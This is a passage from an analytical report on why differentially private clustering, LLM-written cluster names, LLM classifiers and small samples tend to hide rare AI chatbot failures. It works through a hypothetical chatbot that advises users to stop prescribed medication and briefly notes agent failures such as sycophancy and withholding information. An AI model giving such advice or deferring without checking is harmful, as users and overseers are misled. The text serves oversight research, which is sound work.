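The guarantee protects single conversations. For a group of forty conversations, the limit compounds to about e^40, which is too large to matter in practice. A differentially private report can therefore still mention the medication failure, but whether the failure appears depends on how the system finds its categories.

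### How a noise threshold removes rare keywords

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that builds its taxonomy from keywords instead of k-means. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation. The system counts the keywords, and a model proposes a set of topics from the most common ones. The model then assigns each conversation to a topic, and the system repeats this process within each topic to create the next level.

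A rare keyword could reveal that a particular conversation is in the data. The private version therefore adds random noise to each count and keeps only keywords whose noisy count exceeds a threshold:

τ = c × (1 + ln(c/δ)/ε), rounded up,

where c is the number of keywords each conversation can contribute. With five keywords, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the logarithm is 15.4 and the threshold is 83. If all forty medication conversations had the keyword "stopping medication", the noise would have to add at least 44 to its count, which happens about once in 12,000 runs. A keyword that appeared in 120 conversations would almost always survive.

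That calculation applies the whole budget to one set of keywords. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues divided the budget evenly among the levels of the hierarchy and then, within each level, evenly between counting keywords and estimating topic sizes. With three levels, only a sixth of ε goes to the keywords at each level. The table applies the formula to their three privacy settings, for a category of 1,000 conversations that the system is about to divide into leaves.

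| Total ε | Threshold for a keyword | Share of the 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 501 | 50.1% |
| 0.1 | 4,963 | Out of reach |

Even at the weakest privacy setting, a keyword shared by all forty would be kept in only about one in 350 runs. At ε = 1, a keyword has to describe about half the category before it can help divide that category. Adding a fourth level would raise the threshold again, so making the taxonomy finer leaves less information for every level.

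Cohen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because more noise leads to "a coarser hierarchy" instead of an incoherent one. If no keyword survives, the model proposes subtopics from its general knowledge, and the bottom-up taxonomy becomes a top-down one. The categories may still look sensible, so a reader who saw only their names might not realise that they came from the model rather than from users' conversations.

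The prompts make it even less likely that a rare failure will get its own topic. The keyword prompt focuses on the type of question and the information the user wants. The topic prompt tells the model to propose categories that cover most conversations, allows it to ignore outliers, and forbids a "General", "Miscellaneous" or "Other" category. When the model later assigns conversations to topics, it can still choose "Other" if none fits, and the system tries to divide those conversations at the next level. But the model would probably never put the medication conversations in "Other", because they fit well enough under a topic such as side effects.

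### Fewer clusters, better reviews

Urania, the earlier system, is closer to Clio. It uses a private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. For each remaining cluster, a model labels a sample of conversations with keywords from a prepared list of about 200. Another model then writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations. If the list has no keyword for a failure, the description can't mention it.

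Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. As they strengthened the privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Topic coverage, the share of the non-private system's topics that Urania also found, fell from 0.723 to 0.078. The first tightening alone reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't identify which ones from their evaluation.

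When model judges saw a conversation with one summary from each system, they preferred the private one 62% to 70% of the time, including 64% at the strictest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the private summaries may be more concise and focused, but their own examples make those summaries look worse. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania, the private system, filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference was between two poor options. Reviews of individual summaries also can't reveal which topics have disappeared, because a missing cluster has no summary to review.

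Calliope did better than Urania in most of its developers' tests. When a judge saw several conversations and had to choose the matching cluster description, Calliope's descriptions were much easier to match. When the judge had to spot a conversation from another cluster among five that belonged together, the two systems performed about equally. This second test would rarely reveal a rare failure within a cluster. If 40 of the 1,000 conversations in a cluster contain bad advice, a random five include at least one of the 40 only 18% of the time, and the judge sees only summaries.

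One of Urania's privacy tests shows how protecting privacy can conflict directly with finding rare cases. Liu and colleagues created sets of 100 artificial conversations, some of which included one sensitive conversation about health, and checked whether the published summaries revealed its presence. A simple detector scored 0.53 on Urania's summaries and 0.58 on those from the non-private system, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A privacy researcher wants a score of 0.5, but a safety team that suspects one in every hundred conversations is a dangerous one about health would want a score of 1.

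### Counting a category that already has a name

Better algorithms may not recover many of the lost keywords. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown this type of noise to be nearly optimal in most settings. Some of the loss comes from choices such as allowing five keywords per conversation. If Calliope allowed only one and used the whole budget with ε = 1, its threshold would be 15, and a keyword shared by all forty conversations would easily pass. But in most of the forty, that single keyword would probably be about the user's question.

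Differential privacy does much less damage when the category exists beforehand. If a team has already defined "encouraged the user to stop prescribed medicine", the name reveals nothing about the data, so the system can publish the count with a little noise and doesn't need a threshold. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true count of 40 would usually appear as between 37 and 43. Mistakes by the model that assigns conversations to categories would matter far more than the noise.

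Google has built a system of this kind for its Recorder app. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a model sorts transcripts into topics inside secure hardware, and Google receives only noisy totals for each category. Nobody at Google can read the transcripts behind a surprising total, so the choice of categories matters more than it does in Anthropic's safety runs.

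*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The system first looks for categories in the data and keeps those that pass a threshold. A model then proposes more categories to fill the gaps, and the system reassigns the conversations whose original category was dropped. The researchers tested whether another model could answer factual questions about a collection of chatbot conversations from each system's published results alone. At ε = 1, it got 63% right with SHIP, 45% with the best alternative and 6% with Urania.

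The test favours SHIP, as its developers acknowledge, because they designed the system to answer questions that analysts specify in advance, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work. SHIP's approach could still help with the medication failure. If an analyst asked what kinds of health advice the assistant gave, a model might well propose "advice to stop medication" as a category, even if no such category had passed the threshold. A stranger failure that neither the analyst nor the model would propose as a category would still need enough cases to pass the threshold.

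## Cluster names and labels written by language models

Even if the forty medication conversations end up in one cluster and pass every threshold, the analyst sees only a title that a language model wrote. Language models do two labelling jobs, and each can hide a failure. One is naming, where the model reads some of a cluster's members and writes a title for it. If the title leaves out the failure, nobody has a reason to open the cluster. The other is assignment, where the model sorts cases into existing categories. It can put the failure's cases in the wrong category, or fill the right one with cases that don't belong there.

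### Twenty summaries out of a thousand

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 conversations contains all forty cases, and their summaries do mention the bad advice. If the labelling model reads 20 summaries at random, the chance that it sees none of the forty is

960/1,000 × 959/999 × … × 941/981 ≈ 0.44.

The chance that the model receives exactly one relevant summary is about 0.37, and about four times in five it receives at most one. It would be unlikely to write "Encourage users to stop prescribed medication" on that evidence, and the title would be wrong for 96% of the cluster.

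Clio's sample of 50 is only slightly better. It would contain two of the forty on average, and would miss them completely about one time in eight. The instructions that Tamkin and colleagues published limit the name to ten words and require it to reflect most of the statements, "rather than reflecting only one or two". More than half of the samples would contain just one or two of the forty, so a model that followed the instructions would leave the failure out of the name. It should also leave the failure out if the clusters were much finer and the forty made up 40% of a cluster of 100, because they would still be a minority.

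Clio also shows the model some summaries from outside the cluster. These might help bring bad advice into the title if it were common inside the cluster and absent nearby, but they probably wouldn't with only two cases in fifty.

Other systems also describe a cluster by its majority topic. The naming prompt in *TopicMerge* (2026), a method for finding topics in collections of text, requires a label for the "dominant and most central theme". *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example of the result, which it calls "minority-topic overshadowing". Two customers ask about booking train tickets and a third wants to cancel and get a refund, but the model's summary is "Questions about booking train tickets."

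The paper suggests drawing a more varied sample or allowing a short list of subtopics, such as "booking and cancelling train tickets". A list works when the minority is a third of the cluster, but a list with room for every subtopic as common as the forty could have 25 entries. A safety team might do better to keep the ordinary title and have the model report the most worrying summaries separately. The model wouldn't need to rely on a sample, because at the prices and summary lengths in Clio's cost estimate, it could read all 100,000 summaries for about $30.

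The text given to the model also affects the name. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that key terms from the cluster had the most influence on labels, followed by the titles of representative papers. The titles of highly cited papers could produce unreliable labels because those papers were often atypical of their clusters. That is a defect in a map of science, but a safety team might want a second label based on atypical conversations, such as those a detector has flagged.

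### Titles that fit almost anything

Tamkin and colleagues also published examples of Clio's titles for WildChat conversations. One user wanted a list of concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and Clio put the conversation in a leaf cluster about deep philosophical questions. Another wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and Clio put that conversation in a leaf cluster about developing such models. Two levels up, both conversations were in the cluster "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

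That title would also cover the medication conversations, along with a large share of everything else people ask chatbots. An analyst who starts at the top of the tree would have no reason to explore that branch. The two leaf titles are specific, but each parent has to cover all its children, so titles tend to get vaguer further up. Clio's instructions for naming parents include a warning against vague terms, but some vagueness is unavoidable when a few dozen titles have to cover a million conversations.

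Reviewers judged 99% of Clio's titles accurate for 100 clusters of random conversations, and 96% for 83 clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. In the flagged group, the most common fault was describing the type of harm too generically. The reviewers were judging whether each title reflected the cluster's contents, so "Explain side effects of heart and blood-pressure medicines" would count as accurate even if forty of the answers were dangerous.

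### Banning the vague words

One way to get more specific names is to forbid the words that models fall back on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Collaboration Tax*, a study of pairs of AI agents that each saw half of a puzzle and had to solve it together. A model described what had gone wrong in 700 failed attempts, without a list of failure types to choose from. The researchers clustered the descriptions by their wording and had the model name each cluster without using the forbidden words.

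Sun and colleagues banned the words "verification", "verify", "pool", "share", "communicate", "collaborate", "cross-check", "calculation" and "format" from the names to stop the model from giving different failures the same empty description, such as calling every spatial failure "verification". The resulting names include "moved without confirming layout" and "ignored blocked cells in path", which show a reader what to look for in the transcript.

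The ban only partly worked. One name, "failed to verify triangle existence", contains a forbidden word. Ten of the sixteen names use some form of "confirm", "check", "validate" or "verify", so the model often replaced a banned word with a synonym. Even so, most of these names mention what the agents should have checked, such as a wall layout or a bin's capacity, which makes them more useful than "verification" alone.

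The researchers chose 16 clusters because it was the smallest number at which each cluster came mostly from one of the three puzzle families (spatial, relational and constraint). Above 16, the extra clusters only subdivided failures within one type of task. This rule favours clusters that follow the puzzle rather than the mistake. "Failed to confirm wall layout" came mostly from a maze task and "moved without confirming layout" mostly from a cube task, but they may be much the same failure. A mistake that agents made equally often in all three families would tend to be scattered across clusters. Sun and colleagues later sorted the 16 clusters by hand into four stages of a conversation, which cut across the families, though they put the two layout clusters in different stages.

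The prompt in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) gives a language model summaries of all the clusters under one parent and requires names of two to five words that show how each cluster differs from the others. It forbids vague phrases such as "related content". This should make neighbouring clusters easier to tell apart, but the model gets only one summary per cluster, so the names can't reflect anything the summary left out.

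### Three models and twenty categories

Assignment errors are easier to measure than naming errors, because a person can check whether a case belongs in its category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) does so for a widely used list of security risks in software built on language models. OWASP, a security organisation, ranks these risks mainly by expert vote. To compare the vote with real events, Lambros and Wilson had three models independently sort 6,639 incidents, most of them from databases of software vulnerabilities, into 20 candidate risks or "out of scope".

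The share of labels that were right, known as precision, varied enormously between categories.

| Category | Precision | Often confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planted text that overrides a model's instructions) | 93% | |
| Cross-modal safety bypass (attacks through images, video or audio) | 44% | Misinformation, weaponised abuse |
| Hidden context exposure (leaks of a system's concealed instructions) | 31% | Prompt injection |
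| Vector and embedding weaknesses (attacks on a system's numerical representations of text) | 13% | Data and model poisoning |

Lambros and Wilson attribute the differences to how clearly each definition separates a category from its neighbours. An attacker may expose a system's hidden instructions in order to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can fit both categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits misinformation, weaponised abuse and cross-modal bypass. If a classifier can assign only one category to each incident, its tendency to assign one over another partly determines which risk looks common.

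The models' consensus often differed from a person's judgement. One author reviewed 1,200 incidents, labelling each from the text alone before seeing the models' votes and making a final decision. The initial label differed from the consensus 75% of the time, and the final decision overruled it on 553 incidents, or 46%. So on more than a quarter of the incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer after seeing it. The reviewer may have been correcting an oversight, or may have been swayed by the votes. Because there was only one reviewer, the study doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

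Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for these errors. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies a category's count by its precision, to remove cases that don't belong, and divides by its recall, the share of true cases the classifier found. Their statistical model also includes the uncertainty in precision and recall when ranking the risks. When precision is low, the corrected count can be far from the raw count, and a small change in the precision estimate can change it a lot. In the corrected ranking, the plausible ranks for most risks spanned ten or more places. Misinformation ranked second by incidents but thirteenth by expert vote, while prompt injection ranked twelfth by incidents and first by vote.

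Nobody had measured the classifier's recall on reports of AI harm for 16 of the 20 categories, so the model started from an assumed recall of about 1% and scaled the counts up to correct for missed reports. For three risks, including vector and embedding weaknesses, the incident data were too poor to use, so the blended ranking relied entirely on the experts.

The out-of-scope category, for incidents that fit none of the listed risks, caused a problem that no correction could fix. Lambros and Wilson report that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents in it. But they also write that the classifier behind the ranking never used that category and filed every incident under some risk, including the roughly 38% of reviewed incidents that belonged under none. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the classifier counted incidents that might have shown a gap in the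 taxonomy as examples of known risks. One of the newer classifiers they tested recognised about half of the out-of-scope incidents.

The ranking of common risks was still fairly robust, with a correlation of 0.92 between the order based on the classifier's labels and the order based on the reviewer's. Four other models relabelled the reviewed incidents and none produced a reliably better ranking, but all four dated from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might. If categories differ greatly in size, many labels can be wrong without changing the ranking much, but far fewer errors can distort the count for a rare category.

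### Do narrower labels mean less agreement?

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between labellers at two levels of one taxonomy. Three people each labelled 200 failed debates between AI agents, using as many labels as applied. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people both chose by the number that either chose. Agreement was 0.82 for parent categories, such as "consensus failure", and 0.73 for narrower ones, such as "premature consensus".

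Automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84 at the same two levels against a final set of human labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and it can't be compared directly with the Jaccard index used for the human figures because it is never lower for the same pair of label sets. A Jaccard index of J corresponds to an F1 of 2J/(1 + J), so the human figures convert to about 0.90 and 0.84. The conversion is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that the automatic labels matched the final human ones about as well as people matched each other.

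Both comparisons show a modest drop with finer categories. The drop could be much larger for a rare category, because this version of F1 pools all the labels, so common ones dominate it. "Premature consensus" applied to about 60% of the failed debates, whereas agents misread a tool's output in only 14 of 3,211 debates. A random sample of 200 debates would contain about one such misreading, so the score of 0.84 is almost no evidence of whether the automatic labels can find them.

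The automatic labels also came from a multi-step process in which a model first extracted evidence from each debate. When Pitre and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models the whole debate and had them choose labels directly, the results were uneven and especially weak for narrow categories. Even a single label could be unstable, as two runs with almost the same definition of premature consensus agreed on only 81% of debates.

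Broad categories can also be hard to apply. Sun and colleagues had four experts review 100 attempts and judge whether each of the four stages had gone well. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether the agents had combined their information but only 0.40 on whether every claim had a source, which requires checking every value in a long transcript. A team that wants reliable labels may therefore gain more from a question that people can answer easily than from a broader category.

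### Changing the prompt or the model

A company that changes its labelling model or rewrites the prompt may see its categories grow or shrink even if nothing else has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewordings meant to keep a prompt's meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms made a difference of only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

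The effect of prompt wording depends on how much interpretation the task needs. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found significant variation between equivalent prompts on interpretative tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applied 64 prompts to the same texts and found that a model's answers generally varied more on texts that people also disagreed about. For example, "Did the assistant encourage the user to stop taking medicine?" may be easy to answer when the chatbot recommends stopping outright, but it's harder when the chatbot tells the user that she knows her own body best.

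In the largest of these studies, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested whether labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, producing 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and with small models about half were. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. A safety team that compares a failure's frequency in two clusters, or before and after an update, is testing the same kind of hypothesis.

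Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in these errors, while the task explained 21% and the model's accuracy 8%. This is compatible with shifts of up to 28 points, because rewording a prompt could change an individual result even though no style of prompt was consistently safer across many tasks. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases, the researchers could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

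They recommend using human labels where possible. With just 100 human labels, false positives fell to around 10%. But this doesn't work well for rare failures. In the medication example, if people labelled 100 random conversations, they would have a 96% chance of seeing none of the forty.

### When wrong labels fill a rare category

Suppose the company does create a category called "encouraged the user to stop prescribed medicine", and a model assigns conversations to it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula for what the company would measure:

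measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate, r is the share of true cases the model finds, and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly includes.

Suppose the model finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly includes 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it puts 36 of the forty true cases in the category, along with 500 that don't belong, so the company sees a count of 536. If an update then doubles the number of true cases to eighty, the count rises to 572, a 7% increase that could easily be chance. If someone rewrites the prompt and the false positive rate f goes from 0.5% to 0.6%, the count rises by 100 even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

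When a failure is rare, most of the cases a model flags can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. If 2% of references were fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI cautions in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports. It also expects its estimates to change as it refines its taxonomies.

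In principle, the company can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

With the numbers above, this gives forty cases. But the company has to know f very precisely. If people checked 10,000 harmless conversations to estimate f, the standard error would be about 0.07 percentage points, or 70 conversations in every 100,000, which is more than the forty cases the company is trying to count. Reducing the error to ten in every 100,000 would require checking about half a million conversations.

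Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. They tune its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping the share of true cases found above a set minimum, which makes sense for measuring trends. A team that wants to notice a new failure may prefer the opposite balance, because the swamped category is still much richer in failures than the data as a whole. One in 15 of its conversations is a true case, compared with one in 2,500 overall, so a person who read ten at random would have about an even chance of finding one. Pinterest does some of this reading when a sudden increase triggers an alert. The system relabels the same items, and experts review those that most influence the result.

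A model that misses most cases creates the opposite problem, because an empty category looks reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that judged the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the types of defect. In one set of conversations, the model reported no defects. The formula can't correct that zero, which, according to the paper, places no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the conversations.

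## How many transcripts it takes to find the rare categories

An empty category is more informative if people have read a random sample of transcripts themselves, because the size of the sample limits how common the failure can be. Suppose a failure occurs in a share θ of transcripts, and a reader who would recognise it reads n of them at random. The chance of seeing no cases is

(1 − θ)^n ≈ e^(−nθ),

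which falls to 5% when nθ is about 3. A reader who finds nothing in n transcripts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Zero cases in 300 transcripts, for example, suggests a rate under 1%.

By the same formula, someone has to read about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 10,000. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. Finding the medication failure, which occurs in one transcript in 2,500, with the same probability takes about 7,500 transcripts and 250 hours. The minimum of 30 transcripts that Husain and Shankar suggest is enough for failures that affect at least one conversation in ten, but a sample of that size would include one of the forty medication cases only about 1% of the time.

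These figures are for seeing a single case, which a reader might dismiss as a fluke. To have a 95% chance of seeing the medication failure twice, the reader needs about 11,900 transcripts. All these numbers triple if the chatbot words its advice so gently that the reader recognises only one case in three.

### Why broad categories run out first

Saturation, the point at which reading more transcripts stops producing new categories, is a natural place to stop, but it comes much sooner for broad categories than for narrow ones. Suppose a chatbot gives ten kinds of dangerous medical advice, each in one conversation in 2,500 and never two in the same conversation. A reader finds the parent category, "dangerous medical advice", as soon as any of the ten turns up, so 750 transcripts give a 95% chance of finding it. Finding all ten kinds with the same confidence takes about 13,200 transcripts.

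A broad taxonomy can also look saturated because whatever the reader finds fits an existing category. Once the reader has a category for dangerous medical advice, they file the first conversation about stopping medication there instead of creating a new category.

Published research on AI agents shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers and reduced them to six broad groups, such as planning failures and tool errors. They found that several research teams had independently made overlapping broad distinctions, though they accept that others might draw the boundaries differently. Another paper could easily add a narrow category to the sixty without adding a seventh group.

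### The multi-agent study

Pitre and colleagues used their taxonomy of failed debates between AI agents to measure how quickly categories appear. Teams, mostly of three, five or seven agents, answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding, usually over at most five rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 of those that had gone beyond one round.

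The researchers fixed six parent categories in advance: failures of reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and the use of evidence. A language model summarised each failed run and gave it three to eight short tags, such as "answer drift". It then assigned each tag to a parent or left it unassigned. After merging near-duplicates, the model proposed five or six narrower labels for each parent from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers pruned these by hand. A clustering algorithm grouped the unassigned tags, and another model decided whether any cluster should get a new label. Finally, the researchers subdivided labels that had more than 600 distinct tags.

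The paper is inconsistent about how many categories this produced. Its main text gives 24 child labels and 11 leaves, but its appendix lists 26 labels under the six parents, with three of them divided into 11 narrower ones. The appendix is probably right, because its categories total 43, the same number the researchers scored when they checked whether each category belonged in the taxonomy. The saturation analysis also swaps the terms, calling the 26 labels "leaves" and the 11 subdivisions "child" categories, although the subdivisions are the narrowest level.

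To measure saturation, the researchers drew ten random samples of the failed runs at each sample size and counted the categories in each. Samples of 50 runs were enough to find all six parents and all 11 subdivisions, but the 26 labels required much larger samples. The table's predicted share is calculated from the number of runs the appendix gives for each label.

| Runs sampled | Labels found | Predicted from label counts | Chance of including the one sycophancy run |
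|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 83% | 2% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 91% | 6% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 95% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 99% | 62% |
| 3,211 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two middle columns match, so the curve contains little information beyond the label counts. The 11 subdivisions appeared quickly because they belong to three of the most common labels, and even the rarest subdivision occurred in 153 runs. Two of the 26 labels were much rarer, with agents refusing to revise their positions in only five runs and sharing information poorly in 29.

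Sycophancy was among the slowest labels to appear, and it applies to only one run. It covers agents that agree with another agent or with the majority instead of evaluating a claim independently. But "social convergence without verification", a subdivision of premature consensus, covers agents that agree because others agree, and it applies to 1,053 runs, nearly a third of the failed debates. Sycophancy may therefore look rare mainly because another category received most of its cases. Someone who looked only at the sycophancy count could wrongly conclude that these agents almost never defer to one another.

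### What the curve leaves out

The curve must reach 100%, because the full list of labels is whatever the researchers found in the 3,211 runs. It would look the same if those runs also contained ten failures that nobody had named. The curve shows how many runs someone would need to rediscover the known labels, assuming they could recognise each one from a single case.

Several of the study's rules also favour common failures. One measure of the taxonomy's quality was the share of categories that cover at least 5% of the failed runs, or about 161 runs. Ten of the 43 categories fall short of that. The researchers kept them, but deleting them would have improved the score. The researchers also chose which labels to subdivide by size alone, so a rare and dangerous variant inside a medium-sized label would have stayed there. They told the model that reviewed the clusters not to keep "tiny one-off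 labels" in the final taxonomy.

Three annotators who hadn't seen the taxonomy described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 of the failed runs, and the researchers then tried to match these descriptions to it. They matched 98.1% of the errors to a parent category and 93.4% to a narrower label. So about one error in 15 had no narrow label, though most of those still fit under a parent category. This test can reveal gaps that the curve can't, but only for failures common enough to occur in 200 runs and obvious enough for a person to notice. Pitre and colleagues expect new narrow failures to appear in other domains.

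### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed from the categories that appear in it only once. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Imagine taking each failure out of the sample in turn and asking whether its category would be new to someone who had seen only the rest. It would be new only if that failure was the sole case in its category. The share of such failures therefore estimates the chance that the next one will belong to an unseen category:

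P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of failures in the sample and f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one case.

If a team has sorted 500 failures and 15 categories contain one case each, the next failure has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new category. That 3% could be one fairly common kind of failure that the team was unlucky to miss, or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the missing kinds are.

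In the multi-agent study, sycophancy is the only one of the 26 labels with a single run, so the formula predicts about one new label in the next 3,211 failed runs. But this estimate depends on an accurate count of one-off labels, and the model was instructed to discard those. If it had discarded 30 of them, the correct estimate would be 31 new labels, or about one in every 100 runs. A team that wants to know how much it has missed should count the one-off categories before cleaning up its taxonomy.

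The 3/n rule is also less reassuring when many different failures are possible. If a chatbot has 100 failures that each occur in one transcript in 10,000, someone who reads 30,000 transcripts will miss about five of them.

### When transcripts aren't independent

These formulas assume that each transcript is a separate random draw. Suppose the 100,000 weekly conversations come from 10,000 users with ten each, and all forty medication cases come from just four users. A random sample of 7,500 conversations has about a 4% chance of missing every case. If the team instead picks 750 users at random and reads all their conversations, it reads the same number of conversations but has a 73% chance of missing all four users.

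The multi-agent runs are also connected, because different teams of agents often attempted the same questions. A confusing question could cause the same failure in several runs, so the 3,211 runs contain less variety than 3,211 unrelated runs would. Pitre and colleagues accounted for this by grouping runs of the same question when they studied the causes of failures, but they counted every run separately in their saturation analysis.

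Even a random sample describes only the system and period it came from, so finding no failures in thirty thousand transcripts from before an update doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate after it. The 3/n rule also doesn't apply if the team deliberately reads suspicious-looking transcripts. Doing so may find a failure much sooner, but it doesn't give an upper bound on how often that failure occurs overall.

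### Can software find what experts found?

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it and compared the results with lists that experts made. One such list is MAST, a catalogue of fourteen ways that teams of AI agents fail. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), MAST's creators built it from more than 200 transcripts of seven agent systems and grouped the failures into specification problems, misalignment between agents, and verification problems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading and coding the transcripts. The creators then measured how common each failure was in 1,642 runs, according to a caption reproduced in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026).

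*LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether software could recover this list. The system has a language model write 20 descriptive codes for each piece of text. It then groups the codes by meaning, works out which ones are special cases of others, and revises the list over several rounds. If a code appears fewer than six times, the system merges it into a broader code or, if there isn't one, drops it. For a failure that occurs in one transcript in 2,500, it would take about 26,300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least six cases.

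LOGOS produced 286 codes from 785 agent transcripts, and a model condensed them into 30 groups. Another model compared these groups with 17 expert categories, which were MAST's 14 failure modes and their three parent categories. On average, 80.4% of the expert categories had a match, and the best configuration matched 15 of the 17 (88.2%). It missed "conversation reset", where an agent restarts a conversation inappropriately, and "information withholding", where an agent doesn't share something relevant.

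Both failures may be missing only because they were rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to sort failures in its own agents' runs and reports rates of 2.2% for conversation reset and 0.8% for information withholding. At those rates, 785 transcripts would contain about 17 cases of conversation reset and six of information withholding. Information withholding could therefore easily have fallen below the cut-off of six. Conversation reset should have met it, unless the model described it in so many ways that no single code reached six. Either failure could also have been among the 286 codes and then been lost when the model condensed them. Pi and colleagues don't say which happened.

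The comparison also didn't count the eight groups, out of 30, that matched nothing in MAST, including one for gaps in ethical and legal reasoning. Pi and colleagues argue that such groups are often useful discoveries rather than mistakes. That's reasonable for exploratory work, but the 88.2% therefore measures only how much of the expert list LOGOS recovered, not how many of the extra groups were real.

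In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) ran a similar test on robots. Experts had sorted 100 simulated videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks into eight failure modes. A model watched each video and explained the failure. Another model then grouped the explanations several times, with differently worded prompts, and merged the results into one taxonomy.

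The merged taxonomy scored a perfect 1.0 for coverage of the expert list, while single attempts averaged 0.90. BERTopic, a standard program for finding topics in text, scored 0.625. Merging several attempts seems worthwhile, since each may contain categories the others lack.

But a language model scored coverage by comparing the categories' names and descriptions, and it didn't require a separate category for each failure. BERTopic produced only four clusters, with keyword lists such as "the, water, to, mug". When a language model gave the same kind of clusters readable names, such as "robot planning failures", coverage rose from 0.625 to 0.875, even though four categories can't separate eight failure modes. The 100 videos contained an average of more than a dozen cases of each mode, so the test included few failures as rare as those a safety team would worry about. Gupta and colleagues flag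 videos that fit no category as possible rare or new failures, which at least gives someone a short list to check.

Cemri and colleagues found that an automatically built taxonomy could bring language models' labels closer to experts' labels than a handmade one did. They used 117 agent transcripts that four experts had annotated with a list of 20 error types. When a panel of four language models labelled the same transcripts, its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.52 using the experts' list and 0.68 using the automatic one. They measured agreement on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors), so the result doesn't show that the automatic list was better at separating rare failures.

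### Saturated for one kind of system

A taxonomy that covers all of one system's failures may miss many of another's. Cemri and colleagues built taxonomies for six domains, from competitive programming to a simulated marketplace, and compared them in pairs. On average, only 14% of the codes in either taxonomy appeared in both. When they grouped the codes into broad families, such as looping and formatting errors, the overlap rose to 50%. A team that has reached saturation on coding agents therefore has some reason to trust its broad categories in other domains, but very little reason to trust its narrow ones.

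MAST has the same limitation. It is based on agents that shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST because they can't happen without separate employers or private information, so reading another 10,000 transcripts of the original systems wouldn't have revealed them. Conversely, MAST's "conversation reset" doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own record.

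### Do the extra categories help?

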